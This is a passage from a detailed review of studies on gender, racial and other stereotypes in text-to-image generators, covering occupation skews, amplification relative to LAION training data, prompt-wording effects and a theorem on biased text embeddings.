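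Pictures pooled across roles can become more uniform while the pictures of each role become less uniform. Suppose a generator always draws chefs indoors and farmers outdoors. Each role scores 1, while the pooled pictures are half indoors and half outdoors and score 0. If new settings led the generator to draw both roles indoors 80% of the time, the pooled score would rise to 0.28 and the score for each role would fall to 0.28. Kolli and colleagues conclude that, in their data, unrelated contexts pull different roles towards a shared default without making each role more uniform.

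### Men and women in the same job

A generator could do well on all of these head counts and still depict men and women differently. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied this by specifying the gender in the prompt. They prompted four open generators for "a realistic photograph" of a man or a woman working in each of 20 occupations, from electrician to hairdresser. Each pair of pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, started from the same random noise, so only the gender word differed.

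Earlier studies of this kind had looked for cues chosen in advance, such as smiles. Chakraborty and colleagues instead had an AI model describe the pose, gaze, clothes, objects and activity in each picture, and told it to write only "the person" and never mention gender. They grouped the descriptions into recurring visual concepts and fixed the list before comparing men with women. The model then checked every picture for every relevant concept. This procedure reduced the risk of the researchers selecting cues that happened to show a difference.

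To estimate how much of any difference came from the job, they also took the gap between women and men in the job pictures for each concept and subtracted the gap in pictures for prompts that named no job. Suppose 60% of the women and 20% of the men drawn as engineers pose for the camera, while 95% of both do so in portraits with no job named. The gap is 40 points with the job and zero without it, so the job accounts for all 40 points.

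In all four generators, women were less often busy with a task or looking down at their work than men, and more often idle or posing. Men more often held the tools of the job, such as a firefighter's hose or a judge's gavel. One generator, PixArt-Σ, showed the man doing the work in 18 of the 20 occupations. The gaps in activity and head position appeared only when the prompt named a job, not in plain portraits. The gap in bare shoulders was about 60 percentage points in plain portraits and disappeared when the people wore work clothes.

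Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and generator, with average gaps of 1.8 to 9.1 years. In three of the generators, the age gap was larger in better-paid jobs. The gap in pose and activity tended to be larger in jobs where few women work, a relationship that was statistically significant in three generators. However, the jobs with the largest gaps were only weakly consistent across generators, so one generator's results don't predict another's well.

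Women also pose more often than men in the photographs in Google's dataset, and they look younger than men in the online images that Guilbeault and colleagues studied. The generators may have learned both patterns from such pictures, but Chakraborty and colleagues didn't examine any training data.

### Stereotypes in products

Pictures without people can carry stereotypes too. For *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), Choi, Lee and colleagues asked five generators for pictures of eight kinds of product, including cars, laptops, sofas and teddy bears. Some prompts named only the product, while others also named one of nine groups of people, as in "car for women, one product only, no people". Each generator made 20 pictures per prompt, 8,000 in total. An AI model labelled features such as colour and body type, and its labels matched a human check 92% of the time.

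The generators often produced different designs for different groups. Cars for men were mostly saloons, while those for women were compact cars or hatchbacks. Two generators produced menstrual cups for the prompt "cup for women". Flux 2 Pro produced rose gold laptops for women, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 produced chocolate brown teddy bears for Black people.

Choi and colleagues report that all 20 pictures had the same value for an attribute in 852 cases, or 26.6%. They appear to have counted each attribute as a separate case, since five generators, eight products, ten prompts and eight attributes make 3,200 combinations. Some of these cases may be trivial, because one attribute was whether the product had text on it, and finding no text on 20 laptops is little evidence of stereotyping.

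The prompts also asked for products aimed at a group, so some difference between groups was reasonable. The lack of variety within a group is harder to defend, because women don't all want the same colour of laptop. In a smaller test of three generators, adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt reduced the differences between groups by 31%, but two of the generators then produced less varied products for each group.

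The prompts that named no group are closer to everyday use. The researchers compared these default products with the products for each group, using a measure of how far two sets of labels differ, where 0 means identical. The default products were closest to those for middle-aged people (0.22) and White people (0.23), and furthest from those for elderly people (0.30) and women (0.30). Choi and colleagues infer that the default favours middle-aged and White people. Another explanation is that "for middle-aged people" gives little information about how a clock should look, whereas shops do sell clocks designed for elderly people.

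### Stereotypes about countries

Place names in prompts bring in associations with wealth and building styles as well as people. Naik and Nushi prompted for everyday situations such as weddings, parks and meals, first without a location and then with the names of 12 countries, the two most populous on each continent except Antarctica. They measured how similar each country's pictures were to those prompted without a location. Pictures for the United States, Australia and Germany were among the most similar, and those for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea were among the least.

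This fits the Western slant of the training data, including the English captions that Stable Diffusion's developers warned about. But the similarity score doesn't show why two pictures differ. A wedding picture generated without naming a country might look unlike one generated for Nigeria because the generator defaults to a Western setting, or because it draws Nigeria as a caricature. In one example, both generators showed an "office in Ethiopia" in much poorer conditions than image search results did. These results are for generators from 2022, and newer ones may draw the same places differently.

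### Have newer generators improved?

*Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey over time, covering 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. Each model generated three pictures of each of 100 randomly chosen objects. The survey's bias score, which doesn't measure gender or race bias, rises when a model adds things that aren't in the prompt (such as a tree behind an apple), leaves out things that are, keeps adding the same few extra objects, or draws something that a classifier doesn't recognise as the requested object.

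On this score, general-purpose models improved over time, while those adapted for art and anime got worse, often because they drew a particular style or character regardless of the prompt. Lower scores are better, and Stable Diffusion went from −1.64 for version 1.4 to −1.69 for version 2.1 and −1.77 for version 3.5 Large. Stable Diffusion XL, released between the last two, did worse than all three, at −1.45. A generator that adds fewer unrequested objects may also add fewer stereotyped ones, but Vice and colleagues didn't test that.

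Gupta and Brown compared the apparent gender of people in pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion, using 100 pictures for each of 20 occupations. By their count, 77% of the people looked male in both version 1.5 and version 2.1, 81% in Stable Diffusion XL, and 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Between 76% and 83% of teachers looked male in the three older versions, compared with 45% in the newest. The share of pilots who looked male rose from 80–88% in the older versions to 98% in the newest. The share of people who looked white rose slightly, from 57% in version 1.5 to 62% in version 3 Medium.

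Gupta and Brown's shares of men are probably too high, at least in jobs associated with women. They report that 40% of Stable Diffusion XL's nurses looked male, while Kolli and colleagues found about 1%. Gupta and Brown report 42% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which is hard to reconcile with Girrbach and colleagues' finding that women made up 96% of the people shown in nursing jobs across five generators, including that one. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, which labelled far more people in LAION-5B as male than the classifier FairFace did, and they set it to return a label even when it found no face. They also ran Stable Diffusion XL at half its normal width and height. One of them checked 50 labels and agreed with 48, but such a small check could easily miss errors concentrated in a few jobs. Their evidence that version 3 Medium improved is therefore tentative.

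### Commercial generators in 2026

Commercial generators also give mixed results. In a small test by Gupta and Brown, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 drew 80% of programmers and 70% of firefighters as men, while the Stable Diffusion models drew at least 94% of each as men. All 20 of GPT Image 1's construction workers looked male. With only 20 pictures per job, the firefighter result could be off by 20 percentage points.

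*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026), a much larger audit, tested GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana, in the versions available in late January 2026. Each model generated 400 photorealistic pictures for each of four prompts that specified nothing about the person.

| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
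| "a human being" | 1% | 87% |
| "an individual" | 8% | 90% |
| "a person" | 36% | 99% |
| "someone" | 73% | 100% |
| All four | 29% | 94% |

An average over both generators would show 62% women, a moderate skew that matches neither generator. The wording had a large effect on GPT Image 1.5 and a much smaller one on Gemini.

The classifier labelled about 96% of the people from both generators as white. It labelled nobody in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian, and it labelled 38 people in GPT Image 1.5's pictures as Black and 6 as Asian. Direct measurements showed that GPT Image 1.5's people had almost uniformly light skin, while the skin of Gemini's people varied more and was darker on average. Balestri suggests that blush and warm lighting may explain part of this difference, because the measurements included cheeks with make-up on them. Both generators also tended to draw young adults,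 with an average apparent age of 32 for GPT Image 1.5 and 26 or 27 for Gemini.

These results are no better than those of 2023, when at least 70% of the people drawn for "person" looked white. The two studies used different classifiers and wordings, so the rise to 96% may not reflect a real decline in diversity, but the newer generators still hadn't solved the problem.

Later tests of commercial systems cover narrower questions. Choi and colleagues repeated part of their product audit with Google's Nano Banana 2 and again got rose gold laptops for women. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a dataset of generated pictures, includes Midjourney's response to 67 occupations named without a gender. Midjourney drew a woman for only 11. Labour statistics give the share of women in eight of those 11 occupations. Seven are above the 47% average for all US jobs, and the eighth, newscaster, is at 41%.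 The Midjourney results don't show how often it would draw a woman for each job if asked repeatedly.

OpenAI has since released newer models, including Images 2.6, and the exact percentages for GPT Image 1.5 may not apply to them. The gender that OpenAI's generators draw most often has already changed more than once. DALL·E 2 drew mostly men for "person", DALL·E 3 tended to draw women, and GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men again for three of Balestri's four prompts.

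### What the pictures can't reveal

These reversals may reflect new training pictures, but other changes could also have caused them. Gemini's 94% women could likewise have several causes. Its training pictures may mostly show women beside captions with words like "person", or its way of encoding text may place "person" close to words for women. Google may have tuned the model on selected pictures, or on human ratings that favoured young women. A hidden instruction or a language model could also have turned "a person" into a description of a woman before image generation began. An auditor could not tell these causes apart from the 1,600 pictures alone, and generating more would only measure the skew more precisely.

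The right remedy depends on the cause of the skew. If a rewritten prompt specifies a woman, balancing the image-text pairs would barely change the result, because the generator would still draw what that prompt describes. Removing the rewriting step would also change little if the skew comes from the pairs.

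## Comparisons of training data with generated pictures

If a generator learned a skew from its image-text pairs, the pairs should contain that skew too. Stable Diffusion's training data are public, so researchers can compare the share of women in the training pictures for a word with the share in the pictures generated for the same word. But it is hard to decide which of LAION's 2.3 billion English pairs to count as the training data for a prompt such as "A photo of the face of an engineer".

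Seshadri and colleagues made this comparison for 62 occupations with versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. For each occupation, they searched LAION's captions and took a random sample of 500 pairs. They generated pictures with four prompts, which asked for a photo of the worker's face, a portrait photo, and photos of the worker smiling and at work. They used CLIP to label gender, and when seven people checked 200 of the pictures, its labels matched the majority answer 98% of the time.

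### The amplification formula

If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

A positive result means that the generated pictures are further from an even split than the training pictures. In the paper's main example, women make up 10% of the generated pictures of engineers, which is 40 percentage points from an even split. The result is 15 points (40 − 25) when the comparison is with all the training pictures, and zero (40 − 40) when it is with only those whose captions omit gender.

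The paper's detailed results are less clear-cut. Women made up 20.6% of the engineers in the training sample and between 0% and 2.6% of those in version 1.4's pictures, depending on the prompt. Even against a baseline of 10%, the amplification would be at least 7 percentage points. Version 1.5 came closest to the main example, with 10.6% women for the "face" prompt.

Amplification averaged 12.57 percentage points across occupations and prompts for version 1.4 and 12.07 for version 1.5. These averages exclude occupations in which the majority gender in the training data became the minority in the generated pictures. For example, women made up 65% of supervisors in the training sample but only about 14% in version 1.4's pictures. The formula would give 21 points of amplification for supervisors, even though the generator reversed the skew instead of exaggerating it.

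Such reversals are common. In version 1.4, nine occupations reversed for all four prompts. Athletes and authors went from mostly men in the training data to mostly women in the generated pictures, while dentists and supervisors went the other way. For the "face" prompt in version 1.5, 18 of the 62 occupations reversed, so the average for that prompt covers only the other 44. A small average amplification therefore wouldn't mean the generator follows its training data closely in every occupation.

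### Captions that state gender

On average, 59.5% of the training captions stated the person's gender through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name, while the four prompts never did. Among mechanics, captions stated the gender of 68% of the women and 30% of the men. Across the 62 occupations, captions tended to mention women's gender less often when the pictures showed more women (a correlation of −0.46). This fits the habit of mentioning an attribute when it seems unusual.

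The example of mechanics shows how much captions that state gender can affect the measured amplification. Women make up 17.6% of mechanics in the training sample. For every 1,000 mechanics, removing the captions that state gender would remove about 120 of the 176 women and 247 of the 824 men, which would cut the share of women to about 9%. Version 1.4 drew 1.6% women for the "face" prompt, so the amplification would fall from 16 percentage points to about 7 without any change in the generator.

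When Seshadri and colleagues removed captions that state gender for every occupation, average amplification in version 1.4 fell from 12.57 points to 8.66. This left an average of 202 pairs per occupation, so chance alone can put a single occupation's training share off by up to 7 points, though such errors partly cancel out in the average. Some captions that state gender probably stayed in, because the software that guessed gender from first names works less well for names from outside the West.

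Removing these captions may go too far, though. A real network pools similar captions, so pictures captioned "female mechanic" probably affect what it draws for "mechanic". The right baseline may lie between the full sample and the reduced one.

### Captions that resemble the prompts

The same word can also refer to different things in captions and prompts. The random sample for "president" included the presidents of Planned Parenthood, a local business association and a cricket board. When prompted for the face of a president, Stable Diffusion usually generated a national leader, often an American one. The two sets of pictures show different jobs, so there is no reason to expect the same share of women in both.

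To reduce this mismatch, Seshadri and colleagues picked the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt. They measured closeness with SBERT, a text-embedding model separate from Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, so that CLIP's associations would not influence the choice. The average similarity between captions and prompts rose from 0.385 to 0.704. For "president", the selected pictures mostly showed world leaders. For "teacher", they showed people in classrooms, whereas the random sample included a percussion teacher and a yoga teacher.

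The table gives the average amplification in percentage points for each choice of training captions.

| Training captions | Version 1.4, all prompts | Version 1.5, all prompts | Version 1.4, "face" | Version 1.4, "portrait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Random sample without stated gender | 8.66 | 7.97 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
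| Closest to the prompt, without stated gender | 4.35 | 3.59 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

Together, the two adjustments remove about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The software selected captions only by their text, not by who was in the pictures, so the procedure did not guarantee that the gap would shrink. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that much of the original 12.57-point gap came from comparing dissimilar texts.

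This result is weaker evidence that the generator does not amplify bias at all. With both adjustments, average amplification was statistically indistinguishable from zero for the "face" and "smiling" prompts, but not for the "portrait" and "at work" prompts. An average near zero can also hide large positive and negative values for individual occupations. The adjustments change only the baseline, so someone who asks version 1.4 for an engineer will still almost always get a man.

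### Training captions as prompts

Seshadri and colleagues then removed the mismatch by using the training captions as prompts. They generated ten pictures for each caption in the original random sample and compared them with the training pictures. The average amplification fell to 0.68 points.

Much of this agreement is unsurprising, because more than half of the captions state gender, as in "Young male nurse wearing surgical antiviral mask". For those captions, the generator drew the stated gender 98.4% of the time. Amplification was higher, at 2.05 points, among captions that didn't state gender, though some of these still contain strong hints, such as a mention of a beard.

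The generator might also have memorised the captions along with their pictures. To test this, the researchers used the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase the captions. The results barely changed, at 0.69 points overall and 2.49 for captions that didn't state a gender, so memorising exact wording can't be the main explanation.

Seshadri and colleagues treat the 0.68 points as a lower bound, since few people write prompts that match training captions. When prompts are as varied and detailed as those captions, Stable Diffusion produces men and women in roughly the same proportions as the training pictures. A short prompt omits the details that usually came with the word in training. The generator has to fill them in, and it seems to use a narrower range of people and settings than the captions covered.

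### The wording of the prompt

The four prompts name the same occupation but can give very different results. Women make up 29.2% of the attorneys in the training sample. In the pictures generated by version 1.4, they make up 9.4% for "A portrait photo of an attorney", 42.8% for the "face" prompt, 43.1% for the "smiling" prompt and 65.1% for "A photo of an attorney at work".

By the formula, the "portrait" prompt amplifies the skew by about 20 points, while the "face" prompt reduces it by about 14. The "at work" prompt reverses the majority, so the average for that prompt excludes attorneys. An auditor who used only one of these prompts could report that Stable Diffusion exaggerates the shortage of female attorneys, reduces it, or draws mostly women, depending on the prompt.

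Other professions vary just as much. Women made up 2% of physicians for the "portrait" prompt and 59% for "at work", and 16% and 83% of surgeons. Portrait prompts gave fewer women in many occupations, perhaps because captions with the word "portrait" often describe official pictures of powerful men. Several of the captions closest to the "president" prompt were for official portraits of US presidents, but Seshadri and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They recommend using several prompts and choosing a separate set of training captions for each.

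More recent generators are also sensitive to wording. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) looks for prompts that change the gender of the people drawn without naming a gender. In Stable Diffusion XL, a set of prompts meant to favour men gave 90% men, and a matching set meant to favour women gave 50% women. Only about 2% of the prompts revealed the gender. In Flux, automatically found prompts meant to favour men gave 68% men, and those meant to favour women gave 40% women. The share of men differed by only 8 points, about the size of the reported uncertainty, but the researchers had limited the search for Flux to save computation.

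### Matching pictures instead of captions

An earlier paper, *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023), chose the training pictures differently and found widespread amplification. It ignored the captions and used CLIP to compare each LAION picture with a prompt, such as "A photo of the face of a firefighter". It kept pictures whose similarity to the prompt was above 0.27, which left 1.83 million pictures covering about 150 occupations. It then used the same prompts to generate 250 pictures per occupation with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and labelled gender in both sets with the classifier FairFace.

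They counted an occupation's skew as reflected if the generated pictures came within four percentage points of the LAION pictures. Otherwise, they counted the skew as amplified if the generated pictures were further from an even split than the LAION pictures, and as mitigated if they were closer. By this rule, Stable Diffusion amplified the skew in 56% of occupations, reflected it in 22% and mitigated it in 22%.

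When CLIP chooses pictures by appearance, it can select a picture of a firefighter whose caption never mentions the job, which doesn't teach the generator to link the word with how firefighters look. It can also select pictures of women captioned "female firefighter", which could inflate the measured amplification, just as in a keyword search. A public LAION search tool returned mainly pictures of kitchen appliances when prompted for the job "dishwasher".

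Friedrich and colleagues also acknowledge that CLIP's own biases may affect which pictures it finds, and they kept the threshold low to limit this. If CLIP matches pictures of men more strongly to "firefighter", the search will miss some pictures of female firefighters. The training pictures would then look more skewed than they are, and the comparison would understate any amplification.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Seshadri and colleagues also tested version 1.5 with the "face" prompt and published the shares of women for every occupation. Applying the four-point margin to each share's distance from an even split classes 42 of their 62 occupations (68%) as amplified, 11 as reflected and 9 as mitigated, before any adjustment for captions. Amplification is therefore at least as common with their keyword search as with the CLIP search. The dispute is over whether the unadjusted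 comparison is a fair test. Friedrich and colleagues made no adjustment, so their results don't show how much of their 56% would remain after one.

The journal version, *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (2024), reports the same figures and concludes that the shift is hard to attribute to any one component. The training pictures, the training objective and CLIP's associations could all contribute.

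### Generators without text

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, call the evidence from these two studies inconclusive. They point out that a keyword search can miss relevant pictures whose captions don't contain the keyword. To avoid matching prompts with captions, they trained generators that take no text and produce pictures like those in their training set.

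They used two datasets with existing labels: CelebA, with more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, and DeepFashion, a collection of clothing pictures. They generated 10,000 pictures at each of several points in training and applied the same classifier to real and generated pictures. For each attribute, they measured the absolute difference between its share of the generated pictures and its share of real pictures held back from training.

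Attributes that are usually clear-cut, such as glasses, hats and perceived gender, shifted by an average of 0.71 percentage points in CelebA and 0.98 in DeepFashion. Attributes that are a matter of degree, such as looking young or smiling, shifted more, by at least 3.25 points on average in CelebA and 4.73 in DeepFashion.

The classifier probably accounts for much of this difference. Suppose 10% of the faces score just below its cut-off for "young". If the generator makes skin slightly smoother, all of them could cross the cut-off, and the measured share of young people would rise by 10 percentage points even though the faces had hardly changed. Fewer faces are near the boundary between "male" and "female", so small changes affect counts of perceived gender less than counts of apparent age.

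These results fit the prediction that a well-trained diffusion model, with no guidance, roughly reproduces the proportions in its data. Smaller diffusion models shifted the proportions more than the largest one did. Celebrity portraits are far more uniform than web pictures, so the exact figures may not apply to Stable Diffusion. But the results suggest that the denoising process alone is unlikely to cause a gap of 12 points. The more likely sources are the text, the guidance setting (covered in a later section) and the choice of baseline.

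### Predicting generated pictures from co-occurrence

A generator could amplify every skew in its training data and still follow the data closely, in that words paired with more women in training also produce more women in its pictures. Girrbach and colleagues tested for this kind of bias transfer using their labels for the people in LAION-400M.

The researchers started with 3,710 words for social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". Most came from the list that Guilbeault and colleagues had used to study online images, and the rest came from a list of words linked to social stereotypes. For each word, the researchers found all the LAION-400M captions that contained it, kept the pairs whose pictures showed only women or only men, and calculated the share with women. They dropped words that appeared fewer than 100 times, which left 2,261 from the first list and 356 from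 the second.

They then prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 with "A picture of a" followed by the word. They kept generating until they had 100 pictures that each showed one person of recognisable gender, or had made 500 attempts. They fitted a straight line to predict the share of women in the generated pictures from the share in the training pictures. The fit had an R² of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4, with a correlation of 0.80 for both.

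CLIP doesn't generate pictures, so the researchers measured whether a word's embedding was closer to pictures of women or of men. They tested 12 CLIP-type models trained on LAION-400M. In the main comparison, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the test pictures, and was highest for pictures from LAION-400M. The fit was worse for the list of stereotype words, perhaps because it includes many adjectives that often describe things other than people.

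### What R² measures

R² compares the errors of the fitted line with the errors from predicting the overall average for every word:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

R² is 1 if the line predicts every word exactly and 0 if it does no better than the average. An R² of 0.64 means the line's squared errors total 36% of those from using the average. Its typical error is the square root of that, or 60% of the typical error from using the average, so individual words can still be far from the line.

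R² doesn't measure amplification. The table shows four hypothetical generators, all trained on data in which women make up 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pictures for four words, respectively.

| Generator | Women in generated pictures | R² | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the data | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 1 | 0 points |
| Exaggerates every skew | 5%, 35%, 65%, 95% | 1 | +10 points |
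| Softens every skew | 35%, 45%, 55%, 65% | 1 | −10 points |
| Mixes up the words | 40%, 20%, 80%, 60% | 0.36 | 0 points |

The generator that exaggerates has a perfect R² because its shares lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1.5. The one that mixes up the words has no average amplification, but the data predict its pictures poorly. The R² of 0.64 therefore doesn't contradict Seshadri and colleagues or Friedrich and colleagues, because R² measures how well the data predict the pictures rather than how much the generator amplifies bias.

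R² doesn't establish a cause either. Stable Diffusion's text encoder learned from OpenAI's private collection, which also came from the web and probably has many of the same skews as LAION. Even if the encoder were responsible for most of the link between "nurse" and women, counts from LAION would still predict the generated pictures well. In the abstract of the conference version, Girrbach and colleagues write that co-occurrences can "linearly explain" 60–70% of gender bias, while elsewhere they write that a linear fit "predicts" it. "Predicts" is safer, since readers can easily take "explain" as a causal claim.

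The shape of the relationship does hint at amplification. The researchers suggest an S-shaped curve for Stable Diffusion, in which words with a moderate skew in the training data have a heavy skew in the generated pictures. Several occupations in the older study show the same pattern. Women's share of hairdressers rose from 79% in the training sample to 97% in the pictures version 1.4 generated for the "face" prompt, while their share of programmers fell from 23% to 0.2%.

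But Girrbach and colleagues counted all captions with a given word, including those that state gender. If captions state gender more often when it is the less common one for that word, the training shares will look more balanced than the shares in captions that don't state gender. The mismatch that inflated the 12.57 points could therefore produce part of the S-shape. A smooth curve fits only a little better than a straight line, raising R² by one to three percentage points. The researchers think this is because many words that mostly accompany women in the data still lead to pictures of men.

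### Limits of the transfer test

LAION-400M is a stand-in for the subsets of LAION-5B that Stable Diffusion was trained on. Girrbach and colleagues expect the two to have similar proportions. They may not, since *Data Matters Most* found that CLIP-type models trained on LAION's two-billion-pair dataset had more gender and racial skew than those trained on LAION-400M. A poor stand-in would probably lower R², so the true fit for Stable Diffusion could be better than 0.64. The CLIP models in the transfer test were trained on LAION-400M itself, and their results were similar.

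The test measured only direct co-occurrence between a word and the gender of the people shown. Suppose few captions containing "doula" came with pictures of people, but many also mentioned midwives. The generator could learn to link doulas with women through the word "midwife", a link the count for "doula" would not include. Girrbach and colleagues expect that modelling such indirect links would improve the predictions more than fitting a more complicated curve would.

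The fit is also much weaker within narrow groups of words. For 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, the correlation between LAION-400M and CLIP was positive but low. Nearly all the crime words leaned towards men in both the dataset and the model, which leaves little variation for a linear fit to explain. A high R² across thousands of categories therefore doesn't mean the data can predict small differences between similar words.

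The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who don't look white. The 60–70% figure applies only to perceived gender. Middle Eastern-looking people are heavily overrepresented alongside crime words in LAION-400M, which may well affect generated pictures, but this test can't measure how much.

### Newer generators

Neither comparison appears to have been directly replicated on a more recent generator. *How I Met Your Bias* studied Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures of lawyers, but found the LAION baseline too complex to estimate because captions and prompts differ. It instead measured how the share of men changed with the sampling settings, which doesn't require counting the training data.

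Other studies compare generated pictures with a baseline outside the training data. When Girrbach and colleagues compared newer generators with the US workforce, the Flux models exaggerated women's majority in more than half of the occupations held mostly by women, while the Stable Diffusion models more often reduced it. The comparison can't show whether the two families were trained on different proportions of women or responded differently to similar proportions.

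*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) tested DALL·E, Meta's Emu and two Stable Diffusion models. Emu gave more balanced results than the Stable Diffusion models. The researchers couldn't determine whether differences between the models came from their training data or their design, because OpenAI had not disclosed DALL·E's data sources or architecture.

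## Experiments that change the data or the text encoder and retrain

Counts from LAION predict the gender balance of Stable Diffusion's pictures fairly well, but they can't separate the influence of its image-text pairs from that of its text encoder. Researchers can separate the two by retraining. If they train the same network twice, changing only the share of women among the nurse pictures, and the share of women in the output changes, the data caused the difference, apart from chance variation between runs. OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it trained GLIDE with and without filtered images, and Brack and colleagues made one with different captions.

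Few groups can afford to retrain a generator at full scale. The first stage of Stable Diffusion's training alone used about 485 million pairs, and a comparison needs at least two training runs. Even methods that only adjust an existing model often involve costly fine-tuning and require access to its weights or data, according to *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026).

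Researchers therefore train small generators from scratch or fine-tune large ones, continuing a finished model's training on a modest number of new pairs. A small generator has seen only the pictures its makers chose, but it makes mistakes that a large one might not. A fine-tuned generator draws realistic people but keeps much of what it learned before. If fine-tuning on balanced pictures removes its skew, the experiment shows that image-text pairs can change whom it draws by default, but not that pairs caused the original skew.

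### When two prompts have nearly the same embedding

*Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024) studies the text encoder's contribution with a theorem and an experiment. The theorem concerns a generator whose encoder gives "nurse" almost the same embedding as "woman nurse".

The theorem measures the difference between two distributions of pictures by total variation (TV), the largest gap between their probabilities for any kind of picture. If the TV between the pictures for two prompts is 0.05, the share of pictures that show women can differ by at most five percentage points. A TV of 1 means the two prompts never produce the same picture.

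The proof needs two assumptions. One limits how sharply the generator reacts to its prompt: if two embeddings are a distance d apart, the scores (the directions in which the generator moves a noisy picture) differ by at most L · d, for some fixed number L. The other is that "man nurse" and "woman nurse" produce almost entirely different pictures, with a TV of at least 1 − ε for some small ε. If T is the length of the denoising process and

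‖ e("nurse") − e("woman nurse") ‖ ≤ ε / (L√T)

then the pictures for "nurse" and "woman nurse" have a TV of at most ε, while those for "nurse" and "man nurse" have a TV of at least 1 − 2ε.

The proof compares the prompts "nurse" and "woman nurse" throughout the denoising process. At every moment their scores differ by at most L · d. Girsanov's theorem, a standard result about random processes, adds up the squares of these differences and bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence (another measure of difference) between the final distributions by T · L² · d². Pinsker's inequality converts this into a TV of at most ε. "Nurse" therefore produces nearly the same pictures as "woman nurse", and those hardly overlap with the pictures for "man nurse", so "nurse" can rarely produce a man. If ε = 0.05 and every picture for "woman nurse" shows a woman, at least 95% of the pictures for "nurse" do too.

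Kuchlous and colleagues admit that the closeness they need is "an extremely strong requirement". Under their assumptions, the same bound applies to "man nurse" and "woman nurse", whose pictures differ almost completely, so the embeddings of those two prompts must be at least (1 − ε)/(L√T) apart. For ε = 0.05, the distance from "nurse" to "woman nurse" can therefore be at most 1/19 of the distance from "man nurse" to "woman nurse". An encoder that placed "nurse" twice as close to "woman nurse" as to "man nurse" would be clearly biased, but the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

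The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim than the theorem, calling an unbiased text embedding a necessary condition for balanced pictures. The theorem rules out balance only when the two embeddings are nearly identical. If they are close but not nearly identical, a network that is sensitive enough to small differences could still learn from its own training pairs to draw equal numbers of men and women for "nurse". This is consistent with Oko and colleagues' result about encoders that keep the information in the caption.

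### Balanced pictures and biased embeddings

Kuchlous and colleagues first looked for the effect in Stable Diffusion 2.1. For 146 professions, they measured whether CLIP's embedding of the job was closer to the version with "man" or with "woman", and compared this with the share of men in the generated pictures. They found a mild correlation, but because Stable Diffusion also learned from LAION's skewed pairs, they couldn't tell from the correlation whether the embeddings or the training pictures were responsible.

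They therefore trained a small diffusion model on balanced pictures. Stable Diffusion generated the training set of 36,000 images, with 6,000 men and 6,000 women in each of three categories: nurses, philosophers and people with no stated job. All looked white and had black hair. The nurses wore blue scrubs in a hospital, and the philosophers wore tweed jackets in a library.

Instead of a CLIP encoder, the model used word embeddings learned from news text. Other researchers had already studied the gender bias in these embeddings in detail. The embeddings cover only single words, so each picture had three separate labels, such as "man", "nurse" and "person". The similarities in the table are cosine similarities between these embeddings.

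| Prompt | Similarity to "woman" | Similarity to "man" | Women in training pictures | Women in generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.44 | 0.26 | 50% | 59.6% |
| Person | 0.55 | 0.53 | 50% | 50.4% |
| Philosopher | 0.18 | 0.29 | 50% | 44.6% |

The generated pictures are biased in the same direction as the embeddings, although the training pictures were balanced. This is probably because the model also learned to draw women for the word "woman". The embedding of "nurse" is closer to that of "woman" than to that of "man", so a small network that can't fully distinguish the words may apply some of what it learned about "woman" to "nurse".

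The evidence is thin, though. The generated pictures were only 64 by 64 pixels, and some contained no recognisable person. Two reviewers discarded those and any where the gender or job was unclear, leaving 109 nurses, 130 philosophers and 139 people. The paper gives the original number per prompt as 170 in one place and 200 in another, so the reviewers discarded at least a third of the nurses. If male nurses came out blurred more often than female ones, discarding the unclear pictures could produce the skew by itself. The reviewers could also see the scrubs, which might have influenced how they judged an ambiguous face.

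The samples are also small. With 109 pictures, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the result for nurses is only just distinguishable from an even split, and the result for philosophers is not. The 15-point difference between nurses and philosophers is better evidence, since chance alone would produce one that large only about 2% of the time. So the experiment is some evidence that a biased encoder can skew a generator trained on balanced pictures. We can infer little from it about the size of the effect in Stable Diffusion, where the skews are often far larger and the encoder is a different kind of model.

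Biased embeddings can also mislead developers who compare retrained generators. Many use CLIPScore, which rates a picture by how similar its CLIP embedding is to the prompt's. In a test by Kuchlous and colleagues, pictures of male medical workers scored 0.02 higher than those of female ones for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". A generator that became more balanced could therefore score worse even if its pictures fitted the prompt equally well. The researchers propose comparing each picture with both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeping the higher score, which made the results depend much less on the gender ratio.

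### Retraining the encoder on balanced pairs

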